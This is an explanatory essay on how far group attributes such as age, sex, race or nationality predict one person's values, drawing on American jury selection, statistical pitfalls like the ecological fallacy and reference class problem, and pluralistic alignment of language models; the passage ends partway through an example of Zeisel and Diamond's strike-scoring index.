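# How well group membership predicts a person's values: jury selection, simulated respondents and personalized AI

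## What does it mean to predict a person's values from their groups?

Predicting a person's values from their groups means inferring what they care about, or which side they will take in a dispute, from group attributes. These are facts that place a person in a category, such as age, sex, race, religion, education or nationality. American trial lawyers have long made such inferences about prospective jurors, later with help from consultants who ran surveys and mock trials. Developers and researchers now make them with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from large amounts of it. Some of these systems fit their answers to a user's presumed outlook, and others fill in questionnaires in place of human respondents. Groups differ in what their members believe, but it is an open question how well those differences predict any one member's values. Researchers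 were measuring this in jury selection decades before language models could make such predictions.

Rodney Smith stood trial for murder in St. Louis in the late 1990s. He was 20 at the time of the killing, and his co-defendant was 14. During jury selection the prosecutor removed D. M., a 41-year-old Black woman who taught kindergarten through fifth grade. She gave two reasons: D. M. was an educator who worked with children, and she was at "prime age for the mother of these defendants". The defense lawyer pointed out that the prosecutor had kept a white man who had taught for 21 years. She replied that his sex was the difference, because with such a baby-faced defendant "the women are going to be the ones who hung us up". The trial judge allowed the removal, so D. M. never served and the prosecutor's guess about her was never tested. On appeal, Judge Gaertner (1999), in *State of Missouri,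 Respondent, v. Rodney Smith, Appellant*, rejected these reasons. The man taught high school students, who were closer to the defendants in age, and at 49 he could as easily have been their father. The prosecutor had also removed a 49-year-old woman who taught, so age could not explain why she kept him. The appeals court concluded that the prosecutor had removed D. M. because she was a woman, and ordered a new trial.

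Suppose a chatbot has three facts about a user: she is 68, she goes to church and she lives in Texas. She asks for advice because her daughter wants to leave a secure job to start a business and has asked her for a loan. From the three facts, the chatbot might assume that she values caution and family duty, and suggest that she talk it over with her pastor. That may suit her well, but she may also be a retired union organizer who goes to church for the choir. This user is invented, but *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested a similar setup. It compared advice from a model given a user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation with advice from a model given the same user's answers to a questionnaire about values. The first method is called demographic prompting, which means telling a language model a person's group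 attributes and asking it to answer as, or for, that person. Political affiliation is an attitude, so even this version told the model something about what the user thinks. The second method relies on a value profile, a short description of what one person values, drawn from that person's own statements or choices.

### How American lawyers remove jurors

Courts in the United States summon nearly 32 million people a year for jury service, according to *Peer Review* (Offit, 2016), an anthropologist's study of federal prosecutors. Before a trial, the judge, the lawyers or both question a group of these people in a stage called voir dire. Lawyers can ask the judge to remove any number of them "for cause", which means a specific ground for bias, such as a personal interest in the case or a mind already made up. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory challenges, which remove a person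 without any stated reason. In an ordinary federal felony trial, the prosecution has six and the defense ten. Lawyers therefore shape a jury only by removing people, and some of the prosecutors in Offit's study were reluctant to use up their challenges because the next person in line might be worse.

The U.S. Supreme Court barred peremptory strikes based on race in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). It extended the ban to sex in *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), a paternity case in which the state had used nine of its ten challenges to remove men from the jury. When the other side objects, as Smith's lawyer did, the striking lawyer must offer a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is the real one. Lawyers may strike jurors because of their occupation. St. Louis Magazine's *Judging the Jurors* describes a capital trial in which a prosecutor said he removed a Black woman because she sorted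 mail and he had found postal workers "disgruntled". The defense called this explanation a cover for race.

Voir dire also lets lawyers replace guesses based on group membership with facts about the individual juror. A lawyer who defended railroads against injured workers told St. Louis Magazine that he generally preferred white-collar jurors. In a case about a back injury, one blue-collar man said under questioning that he had had back surgery and returned within two months to a job moving 50-pound bags of flour. Judged by his group attributes, he was someone to strike, but his own history made him an excellent juror for the railroad. But the time for questioning is short. Another lawyer in the article said he sometimes had an hour or two for the whole panel and relied on generalities for the rest.

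### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

In AI, guessing a person's values from their groups is part of pluralistic alignment, which means designing systems to serve people whose values differ, rather than one averaged set of preferences. Developers usually tune a language model on people's ratings of its answers, which pushes it toward whatever raters prefer on average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, objected that this treats disagreement between people as noise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts pluralistic alignment with aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default".

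Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do. A hypothetical example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) helps to tell them apart. Suppose a city is deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, and 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions and 20 percent want no change.

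A model with *Overton pluralism* presents all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public regards as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. To list the reasonable answers, a developer has to find out which views people hold, which can be done with a survey of the population. The developer needs no information about the user. The Texan with the daughter would get the arguments for and against the loan, as would anyone else who asked the same question.

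A model with *steerable pluralism* answers from a perspective that someone specifies, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. If the perspective is a school of moral philosophy, the developer can check the model's answers against texts. If it is that of a group, say Texans over 65, the developer needs answers that such people have actually given, and will find that they disagree among themselves. If it is that of one user, the developer needs her own statements or choices. Demographic prompting often substitutes the group's perspective for the user's. Sorensen and colleagues warned that attributes defined too broadly risk stereotyping the people they stand for. According to Wu and Bodhwani, adding a group label must do more than change the model's answers; it must bring them closer to the group's real answers.

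Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer about as often as people in the reference group do. If asked the question many times, it should choose broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and the status quo 20%. In symbols, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M and P_H are the probabilities that the model and the humans give answer y to question x for reference group g. This requires good data on groups, but not a record of which resident gave which answer. It suits a silicon sample, which is a set of survey respondents simulated by a language model, but is less helpful to a user who wants a single piece of advice.

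Most of the research that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed tests systems against the answers of groups. They sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism and by whose answers defined success. A paper could count more than once, and 31 of the 38 resulting entries used a country or a demographic subgroup. Their scheme has no column for individuals because they treat personalization as a neighboring field, where success is evidence of something different. A system can predict one user's answers correctly and still misrepresent the population, or represent the population accurately and still be wrong about that user.

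Sorensen and colleagues propose tests in which a "jury" of people scores a model's answers. The developer estimates how each juror would score an answer, then combines the scores with a formula that can give more or less weight to the least satisfied juror. Estimating each person's scores may take a great deal of data, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing the amount needed by grouping jurors by salient characteristics such as nationality. Lawyers in voir dire also rely on group membership when they know too little about a particular person.

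### The average, the spread and the single answer

A claim about "what older Texans think" can refer to any of three quantities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reprints a Pew Research Center question that shows how they differ. It concerns how high a priority the federal government should give to spending more on education for the sake of future generations.

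| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% |

If the answers are numbered 1 to 4, the group's average is about 1.62, which falls between the first two answers, so no respondent could have chosen it. The whole column of percentages shows the spread. Any one member's answer is a single row, but the table doesn't show which one.

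A prediction method can do well on one kind of accuracy and badly on another. Individual accuracy is the share of a real person's answers that a prediction about that person gets right. Distributional accuracy is how closely the spread of predicted answers matches the real one, regardless of who gave which answer. Predicting "top priority" for every respondent is right for about 54 percent of them, but it has poor distributional accuracy because it leaves out everyone who answered differently. Assigning the four answers at random in the correct proportions matches the real spread, but the chance of being right about any given person falls to about 41 percent (the sum of the squared shares).

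Even a perfect spread can hide errors about the groups inside it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80 percent choose option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model gets them exactly backwards. For the whole population the prediction is still half and half, which is correct. A common measure of the error is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real shares:

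TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance is zero for the population and 0.6 for each group. It can also be small when the model misses a minority view entirely. If a group splits 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers and the model predicts 70, 30 and zero, the model misses the view of one person in ten, but the distance is only 0.1.

A pollster wants to know the spread of answers in a group, but the Texan wants advice that fits her, and the prosecutor in Smith's trial needed to know about D. M. Both of these cases require predicting one person's answer, which is where within-group variation (disagreement among people who share the same group attributes) causes the most error. Even so, a weak prediction may be useful to a lawyer who selects many juries, even if it is wrong about a large share of the people he removes. One prosecutor compared jury selection to a race with eight horses,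 of which he could eliminate four. He did not expect to be right every time, only often enough to have an advantage over a career.

### What the studies measure as "values"

Psychologists use the word "values" in a fairly strict sense. Poole and Jahanbakhsh follow Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as stable principles that hold across situations and shape how people make decisions and settle trade-offs. His refined theory has 19 values. Its questionnaire describes 57 people, and respondents rate how similar each one is to themselves from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then score each value against the respondent's own average, so a profile shows which values she prioritizes but not how strongly she holds them in absolute terms. They say they want the advice to reflect users' priorities, not to predict what users will choose.

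Most of the evidence concerns something narrower than values. Much of it consists of answers to survey questions. OpinionQA, the collection from which Jo took the education question, has 1,506 questions from Pew's surveys. Each answer gives an opinion on one policy, in one wording, at one time. Two people can both call education a top priority, one because they value equality and the other because they value economic growth, and then disagree on the next question.

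Other studies ask people to rate a piece of text, for example as safe or unsafe, or to choose the better of two AI responses. These judgments come closer to what a chatbot needs, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that they depend on what people were shown. People can't choose a view that none of the responses expressed, and a user may engage with an answer without endorsing it. Researchers also have to ask the same person more than once to tell a lasting preference from a passing one.

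Jury research measures verdict leanings, the measure furthest from values. The prosecutor in Smith's case guessed that a 41-year-old woman would feel motherly toward the defendants and that this feeling would lead her to vote against conviction. The second guess could be wrong even if the first was right, because the evidence, the judge's instructions and the other jurors also influence a juror's vote. One of the prosecutors Offit studied kept a woman on a jury after learning that her father was a judge known for lenient sentences in drug cases. The jury convicted, and the prosecutor felt that he had been right to keep an open mind. The verdict showed how she voted, but not whether she shared her father's views on sentencing.

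## How can a real group difference say so little about one member?

Even if the prosecutor in Rodney Smith's trial was right that women were more reluctant than men to convict such a young-looking defendant, how often she was right about a single woman would depend on how many women, and how many men, were reluctant. For any value with two possible answers, a short formula gives the best accuracy anyone can reach from group membership alone.

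### The limit on guessing from a group

Someone who knows only a person's group can do no better than guess the more common answer in it. If 60 percent of the group says yes, a guess of "yes" is right for those 60 percent and wrong for the other 40. Over a whole population, the best possible accuracy is

A = Σ w_g × max(p_g, 1 − p_g)

where w_g is the share of the population that belongs to group g, and p_g is the share of that group that says yes. The number to beat is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer in the whole population.

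In an invented population of two equal-sized groups, 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second support a policy. Half the whole population supports it, so guessing a person's view without knowing their group will be right 50 percent of the time. Anyone who knows the groups will guess "yes" for members of the first and "no" for members of the second, and will be right for six people in ten and wrong for four. A 20-point gap between the groups therefore improves the accuracy of the guess by 10 points.

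Statisticians often describe the same data by explained variance, the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups:

R² = Σ w_g (p_g − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of the whole population that says yes. In the example, each group is 10 points from the overall average, so the top of the fraction is 0.01 and the bottom is 0.25. Group membership explains 4 percent of the variance, and the other 96 percent lies within the groups. Jury researchers often use this measure when they relate jurors' traits to verdicts. It tends to look less impressive than accuracy, even though "4 percent of the variance" and "right 60 percent of the time instead of 50" describe the same groups.

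If support is instead 80 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, the gap is still 20 points and explained variance is slightly higher, at 4.8 percent. But most people in both groups say yes, so the best guess is "yes" for everyone. That guess is right 70 percent of the time, the same as the majority baseline. Knowing the group never changes the guess, so it adds nothing to accuracy and doesn't help a chatbot that has to assume one answer or the other about its user. It does change how confident the guesser should be, which can help a lawyer who has one challenge left and must decide which of two jurors to remove.

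### Why the same gap is obvious in a survey

The 60–40 gap is easier for a pollster to detect when she samples more people. If she draws one person at random from each group, there is a 36 percent chance that the person from the more supportive group is a supporter and the other is an opponent. There is a 16 percent chance of the reverse and a 48 percent chance that the two agree. If she draws ten people from each group, the sample from the more supportive group has more supporters about 76 percent of the time. With 100 from each, this rises to more than 99 percent.

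Individual differences average out in larger samples, even though each person is no easier to predict. With n people from each group, the difference between the two sample shares has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the true gap) of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n). This is 69 points for n = 1, much larger than the 20-point gap, and about 7 points for n = 100.

Much smaller gaps can also be real and easy to detect. A survey of 5,000 people from each group would almost certainly find a statistically significant difference between 52 and 48 percent, yet knowing a person's group would raise the best possible accuracy in guessing their answer only from 50 percent to 52. Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, which is different from measuring how much the groups overlap.

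### When places stand in for people

Averages can even point the wrong way. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, objected to a common habit among sociologists, who lacked data on individuals and used correlations between areas instead. He took the 1930 U.S. census and calculated correlations both ways, for people aged ten and over. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.)

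| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Across the nine divisions, the percentage of Black residents was almost perfectly correlated with the illiteracy rate, but among individuals the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was weak. Immigrants were more likely than native-born Americans to be illiterate, but they lived mostly in states where few people were, so someone who looked only at the states would have concluded the opposite. Inferring a relationship among individuals from one among groups is now called the ecological fallacy.

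The reason lies in what the area figures leave out. New England had about 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those two totals are compatible with every Black resident being illiterate and with none being so. (The true number was about 4,000.) A correlation between areas uses only such totals, while a correlation between individuals depends on how the two traits overlap inside each area. Robinson derived the exact relation, which can be rearranged as

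r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

where r is the correlation between individuals, r_e the correlation between areas and r_w the average correlation inside areas. The squares of η_X and η_Y are the shares of variance in each trait that lie between areas, so they are explained variance again, with areas as the groups. Every division had far more literate than illiterate people, and illiteracy varied much more within divisions than between them. That makes η_Y small, and even a correlation of 0.946 between areas adds little to r.

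In the same census, about 16 percent of Black Americans were illiterate, against fewer than 3 percent of white Americans. This sixfold difference mattered a great deal for public policy, but knowing a person's race didn't improve a guess about whether they could read. Most people in both groups could, so "literate" was the best guess for everyone, and it was right for 96 percent of the population. Race explained about 4 percent of the variance in literacy, as in the 60–40 example.

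### One person, many groups

The 68-year-old Texan whose daughter wants a loan belongs to many groups. Suppose she is both a churchgoer and a retired union organizer, and that 65 percent of churchgoing Texans over 65 would advise the daughter to keep her secure job, while only 40 percent of retired union organizers would. Both figures could be correct, but they give different probabilities that she would offer this advice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: the probability assigned to a person depends on which group we count her in. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief.

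Narrowing the group to people who share all her attributes quickly leaves too few people to estimate from. Eight attributes with four levels each make 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. A survey of 2,000 people can cover at most 3 percent of them, and most of those covered would contain only one person. Estimating the share who say yes in each combination to within about 5 points would take about 25 million respondents, even if they were spread evenly. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, make the same point about life insurance. An insurer that looks for past customers identical to Alice in every way will find none, so it must include people who differ from her, and it has many ways to choose them.

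They also give a case in which using the wrong reference class led to an insult. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race alone might have supported her guess. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so his clothing gave her a far better reference class than his race did.

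A statistical model has the same problem. It fills the empty combinations using data from similar people, and its design determines who counts as similar. Two equally accurate models can therefore give the same woman different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert show that this is less of a worry across a large population. Suppose two models disagree about many people, and for one set of them the first model predicts 70 percent support and the second predicts 40. Those people form a reference class of their own. The average of their actual answers cannot match both predictions, so those answers will show that at least one model is wrong, and its developer can correct it. Repeating this check removes large and widespread disagreements, but the check needs many people and cannot settle which probability is right for the Texan alone.

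Developers sometimes check that a score is calibrated within groups. For example, among women to whom a model gives a 60 percent chance of saying yes, about 60 percent should say yes, and the same should hold for men. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that a score of 60 still need not mean the same thing for everyone, because people belong to many groups at once. Half the women with that score might be churchgoers, 80 percent of whom say yes, and half non-churchgoers, 40 percent of whom do. The score would then be calibrated for women overall, but too low for the churchgoers and too high for the non-churchgoers.

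### How much group attributes predict in practice

American commentators often explain elections by demographic blocs, so voting is a demanding test. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used voter surveys from the American National Election Studies from 1952 to 2020. For each survey, they trained a model on 80 percent of respondents and tested it on the rest. They used logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick up combinations such as "older white women without a degree". Both methods gave nearly the same results. The random forests' average results were as follows.

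| What the model knew | Presidential vote (two parties) | Democrat or Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, education, income | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| These plus religion, church attendance, region, marital status, work, home ownership and others | 67.4% | 67.2% |

A fair comparison is with the majority baseline, the accuracy of guessing the winner for every voter, which is above 50 percent in any election that isn't a tie. In 1972, when Richard Nixon won about 62 percent of the two-party vote, guessing "Nixon" for everyone would have been right nearly as often as the five-attribute model was on average. Kim and Zilinsky acknowledge that demographics add even less in lopsided elections. Finer predictions were harder still. On a seven-point scale of party attachment, predictions from the five attributes were right for about a quarter of people.

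The researchers then added each respondent's party to the model. With party included, accuracy never passed 85 percent before the 1992 election, but from 1996 on it was generally at least 90 percent. Party is itself an attitude, so the model was now predicting one political choice from another. Still, the improvement makes it hard to blame the weak demographic results on random or careless answers. The votes were predictable, but age, race, sex, education and income carried little of the information needed to predict them.

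The accuracy figures show no significant trend over the 70 years these averages cover, which is evidence against the idea that American groups have sorted themselves into opposing camps over that time. Kim and Zilinsky suggest that between 2012 and 2020 education came to divide voters more, while race seemed to divide them less. *Polarized About Not By Race and Gender* (2025) disputes the idea that the racial gap is narrowing and the gender gap widening. It finds that both gaps have changed little in recent decades, while Americans have become more polarized in their attitudes about race and gender. The two papers disagree on the recent trend for race, but both find that attitudes increasingly divide voters while the demographic divide as a whole stays about the same.

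Kim and Zilinsky also found one piece of contrary evidence when they calculated the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen Republican voter as more likely to vote Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic voter. It rose by about 0.0019 a year, or roughly 0.13 over the whole period. Demographics therefore seem to have become better at ranking voters, though no better at classifying them. This can happen because, as the 80–60 example shows, the gap between groups can grow without either group crossing 50%.

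Group attributes can also predict well for some people and poorly for most. Black voters have favored the Democratic Party by a wide margin for decades, so a guess about one Black voter is usually right. How much this improves overall accuracy depends on the size of the group. Suppose that one voter in eight belongs to a group that votes 90 percent for one party, and the other seven split 55 to 45 against it. The best accuracy from group membership is then 59 percent, compared with about 51 percent from guessing the same party for everyone. The 59 percent is an average of guesses that are right 90 percent of the time for the small group and 55 percent of the time for everyone else.

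Votes are also only a rough stand-in for values. The groups whose values psychologists have studied most are countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three datasets that measured values in different ways and together covered about 169,000 people: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships with others and competence. Only conformity values, such as obedience and self-restraint, showed a pattern suggesting that people might share them within a culture but differ across cultures.

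If most people everywhere rate autonomy highly, a system that predicts a high rating for a Norwegian because she is Norwegian will usually be right, but it would have been right without knowing her country. High accuracy on such a value is therefore no evidence that nationality was informative. Countries are more likely to differ on conformity, but even there people within a country may differ widely.

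*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared groups on 22 social variables, such as moral attitudes, values and trust, across six kinds of category, including gender, age and education. It measured how much the groups' answers overlapped and found large similarities. Overlap was smallest between countries. In an example on Science Trends, British and Polish respondents had about 86 percent of their responses in common. With that much overlap, someone guessing from one response whether a British or a Polish person gave it would be right at most 57 percent of the time, if the two were equally likely.

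But a group difference can still matter when overlap is high. On a yes-or-no question, overlap is one minus the total variation distance, so it is 80 percent for both the 60–40 groups and the 80–60 groups. Knowing the group improves the guess by 10 points for the 60–40 groups, whose majorities give different answers, but doesn't improve it for the 80–60 groups, whose majorities give the same answer. Neither overlap nor explained variance shows whether the majorities agree.

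### When people disagree with themselves

Some prediction errors occur because people answer inconsistently. They misread questions, change their minds or have no settled view, so some give a different answer when researchers repeat a question a few weeks later. An error in predicting an answer that the respondent would not repeat is not entirely due to a flaw in the predictor.

Researchers can adjust for this by dividing a method's raw accuracy by the share of their own answers that people repeat on a retest. Suppose a method predicts 68 percent of answers correctly, and people repeat 80 percent of their answers. The method's normalized accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85 percent, which means it predicts people's answers 85 percent as well as their own earlier answers would.

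The 85 percent figure can easily make the method seem more impressive than it is. If 60 percent of people give the most common answer, guessing that answer for everyone has a normalized accuracy of 75 percent. The method beats that baseline by 10 normalized points, or 8 raw ones. Any normalized score should be reported with a normalized baseline.

A predictor can also score higher than a person's self-agreement, although self-agreement is often called a ceiling. Suppose each person has a stable opinion on a yes-or-no question but accidentally gives the wrong answer 11.3 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers will agree about 80 percent of the time. A predictor who knew her stable opinion would match any single answer 88.7 percent of the time, because only one answer could be wrong instead of two. Dividing 88.7 by 80 gives this predictor a normalized accuracy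 of 111 percent. On these assumptions, the method with 68 percent raw accuracy reaches about 77 percent of the highest possible accuracy, rather than the 85 percent found by dividing by self-agreement.

Retest scores also depend on the time between the two surveys. A person may repeat an answer because she remembers it, or change it because something happened in between. This makes results from studies with different gaps hard to compare.

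### What experts may tell a court about one case

Courts regularly have to decide whether knowledge about a group justifies a conclusion about one person. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, point out that scientists usually study groups, while a trial concerns one defendant, one illness or one witness. They distinguish *framework evidence*, which describes a general finding, from *diagnostic evidence*, which applies it to the case. An expert gives framework evidence by testifying that people are worse at identifying strangers of another race, and diagnostic evidence by testifying that this witness identified the wrong man. Diagnostic evidence depends on a sound general finding, but experts may be unable to apply even a sound finding to one case.

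Researchers who study eyewitnesses are unusually strict about applying general findings to individuals. They will explain what makes identifications unreliable, but nearly all hold that their science cannot determine whether a particular witness is right. On this view, an expert should not even give a probability that the witness is correct, such as 27 percent. Many courts accept this restriction, but others have used it as a reason to exclude experts. A North Carolina court, for example, approved excluding an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene.

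In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, judges separate the two steps more clearly. A plaintiff who blames her leukemia on dry-cleaning fluid must first show that the chemical causes leukemia in people exposed to similar doses, and then that it caused hers. In 1993, the Supreme Court told federal judges in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* to examine the scientific validity of expert testimony. Faigman and colleagues found 17 federal cases that discussed the distinction between the two steps in substance before that year, and 512 afterward. But courts usually examine the second step much less carefully than the first.

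The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a sex discrimination case. The sociologist William Bielby drew on research about workplace stereotypes to testify that Wal-Mart's policies left its pay and promotion decisions vulnerable to bias. The Court found this far short of proof that the company had a general policy of discrimination, because Bielby could not say how often stereotypes had affected those decisions, a number that research on employers in general did not provide.

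Experts in other fields testify directly about the individual. Faigman and colleagues note that courts have let fingerprint and firearms examiners declare a match to the exclusion of every other finger or gun in the world. DNA analysts, whose method is far more powerful, instead report how likely it is that a random member of the population would match. This difference comes more from each profession's habits than from the strength of its evidence, and judges have mostly accepted those habits.

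By this division, "women are less willing than men to convict a young defendant" is a framework claim, and "D. M. will not convict" is a diagnostic one. An expert witness who wanted to testify that D. M. would not convict would have to justify inferring this from the claim about women. The prosecutor made the same inference when she removed D. M. with a peremptory challenge, but nobody had to establish whether her prediction was likely to be right.

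## How did lawyers and jury consultants pick jurors, and how often were they right?

Trial lawyers seldom find out whether they were right about the jurors they remove, because those people go home before the trial begins. For most of the twentieth century, lawyers relied on their own experience and on rules of thumb learned from one another. In the 1970s, social scientists began offering them surveys and statistics, a practice known as scientific jury selection. Only a few researchers have found ways to check either method against how jurors voted.

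### Courtroom folklore

In *Attorney for the Defense*, the famous American defense lawyer Clarence Darrow (1936) advised keeping any Irishman on the jury when the client was poor, because he would be sympathetic and imagine himself on trial. Darrow also considered Jews and agnostics safe. He called Presbyterians "cold as the grave", thought Baptists were worse, and said Lutherans almost always convicted, especially Scandinavian ones. He expected wealthy men to convict too, unless the charge was something like selling worthless stock. Other lawyers had cruder rules. Cleary, in *Scientific Jury Selection*, quotes a rule against choosing anyone whose occupation began with the letter P, including preachers, plumbers and psychologists.

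Darrow did not think his rules were reliable. He wrote that there was "no sure rule by which one can gauge any person", because a wife, a friend or an enemy could change a man's most important views. He would also break all his other rules to choose a man who laughed, which meant judging him as an individual rather than by his group.

Darrow's opinion of women jurors shows how little evidence a rule could rest on. He defended a man accused of selling alcohol during Prohibition. He removed all but two of the women on the panel, and the jury failed to agree. The four women on the second jury would not change their verdict. When the third panel included six women, the two sides gave up on the case. Darrow concluded that he did not want women on his juries, though he had seen only six serve, all in the same case, and never learned how the women he removed would have voted. Some of the women he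 removed stayed at the courthouse wearing white ribbons, the badge of the temperance movement. In a liquor case, those ribbons were much better evidence of how the women would vote than their sex was.

More experience might not have corrected him. *Practicing Attorneys' Jury Selection Strategies* (Penrod, 1980) studied 19 Boston attorneys who had taken part in an average of 96 jury trials each. A lawyer with that much experience has seen many verdicts, but each one also depended on the evidence, the judge and the opposing lawyer. He also doesn't see how the people he struck would have voted.

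### From the Harrisburg Seven to Joan Little

In early 1972 the federal government tried the priest Philip Berrigan and six other antiwar activists in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. According to The New York Review of Books, prosecutors accused them of conspiring to kidnap Henry Kissinger, blow up heating ducts in Washington and vandalize draft boards. Jay Schulman, a sociologist at Columbia University, suspected that the government had chosen Harrisburg because it was conservative, and he and several colleagues volunteered to help the defense. Cleary reports that they surveyed more than 1,000 residents and conducted follow-up interviews. They used the answers to build a demographic profile of the people most and least likely to sympathize with the defendants. The lawyers then used the profile to choose jurors. The jury could not agree on most charges and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling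 letters out of prison.

Cleary calls this the first use of scientific jury selection, although Fukurai, Butler and Krooth list the 1968 trial of the Black Panther Huey Newton as an earlier example of systematic methods. The result made the approach famous, but it is weak evidence that the profile worked. The government relied almost entirely on an informer with a long record of lying, so another jury might also have refused to convict. The defense was also badly wrong about at least one juror. Zeisel and Diamond (1978), in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, note that a mother of four conscientious objectors held out for conviction. That fact about her family was much more specific than her age or religion, but it still suggested the wrong vote.

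McConahay, Mullin and Frederick (1977) described the method in detail in *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones*. They had used it for the defense of Joan Little, a 20-year-old Black prisoner in North Carolina accused of murdering a white jailer whose body was found in her cell. Their work had five stages.

1. *Survey.* The team interviewed a random sample of people in Wake County, where the trial would take place. It asked what they thought about Little's guilt and recorded their age, education, politics and other characteristics. The survey and the model built from it cost about $35,000.
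2. *Statistical model.* A computer program divided the sample into groups whose members had similar opinions about the case, such as young Democrats with a college education. Within each group, the team used multiple regression, a method that estimates how much each of several characteristics contributes to a prediction. For one group the useful predictors might be sex, religious attitudes and income. For another they might be sex, the magazines people read and the presidential candidate they preferred.
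3. *Predictions.* Prospective jurors filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds before they came to court. The model turned each set of answers into a likelihood that the person would favor acquittal before hearing any evidence. It also showed how many favorable people were in the pool, so the defense could pass over an acceptable juror early on if better ones were likely to come.
4. *Ratings in court.* Observers scored each person from 0 to 30 for authoritarianism, a set of traits that includes rigidity and deference to authority. Others rated body language from 1 to 5. The lawyers and Little gave their opinions, and so did a psychic, whom the team valued partly for the publicity.
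5. *Strikes.* The team compared its ratings in a huddle and decided to accept the person, reject them or ask more questions. To reject someone, the lawyers first tried to have the judge dismiss them for cause, which saved peremptory challenges. By the time they chose the twelfth juror, they still had 13 of their original 14.

McConahay and colleagues used group attributes because jurors might lie about whether they had already made up their minds, but were less likely to lie about their age or education. The model also used jurors' preferred candidate, which is an attitude, and their choice of magazines, which may reveal one.

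The researchers expected the model to be right 85 to 95 percent of the time, but they could not test this. They interviewed some of the people they had rejected, but those people had not heard the evidence. The jury acquitted Little in 78 minutes, although the judge called the case against her one of the weakest he had seen in more than 20 years.

They also pointed to 15 trials in which defense teams had used these techniques and avoided conviction. If each team had a 50 percent chance of avoiding conviction without the techniques, the chance of all 15 doing so would be 0.5¹⁵, or about 3 in 100,000. But if the prosecutions were so weak that each had a 90 percent chance of failing anyway, the chance would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent.

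The team thought its most important contribution was getting the trial moved. In the county where the jailer died, 38 percent of survey respondents rejected the idea that Little had killed him in self-defense, as did 36 percent in the nearby county where the judge first planned to hold the trial. In Orange County, farther west, only 18 percent did. The judge moved the trial to Wake County, which is in the same region as Orange. The defense could choose between counties using the spread of opinion in each one, without knowing what any single resident thought.

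### The jurors who stayed to watch

Zeisel and Diamond asked the jurors whom lawyers had removed to stay for the trial, to find out how they would vote. They studied 12 criminal trials before three federal judges in northern Illinois. The removed jurors sat in the front row of the public seats as a shadow jury. They saw the exhibits and left the room whenever the real jury did. At the end they voted in secret and then deliberated. The lawyers had submitted their strikes on paper, so the jurors did not know which side had removed them and could not hold it against that side.

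The researchers scored each lawyer from −100 to +100 on how their strikes changed the balance of opinion in the pool. A score of +100 means that the strikes improved the balance as much as possible, zero means that they left it unchanged, and −100 means that they worsened it as much as possible.

Case 10, the trial of a married couple accused of preparing false tax returns, shows how the index works. On its first ballot, the jury voted 11 to 1 to convict. The defense had removed six people, all of whom would have convicted. The prosecutor had removed five, of whom one would have convicted, three would have acquitted and one declined to take part. Zeisel and Diamond split the missing vote in the same proportions as the other four, counting it as 0.25 for guilty and 0.75 for not guilty. That makes 11 + 6 + 1 + 0.25 = 18.25 votes out of 23 for conviction, or 79 percent.

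To make the trials comparable, the researchers scaled each pool to 28 people, enough for a jury of 12 and all the challenges available to both sides. In Case 10, this gave 22.2 votes to convict and 5.8 to acquit.

- With perfect strikes, the prosecutor would have removed all 5.8 votes for acquittal, leaving 100 percent in favor of conviction.
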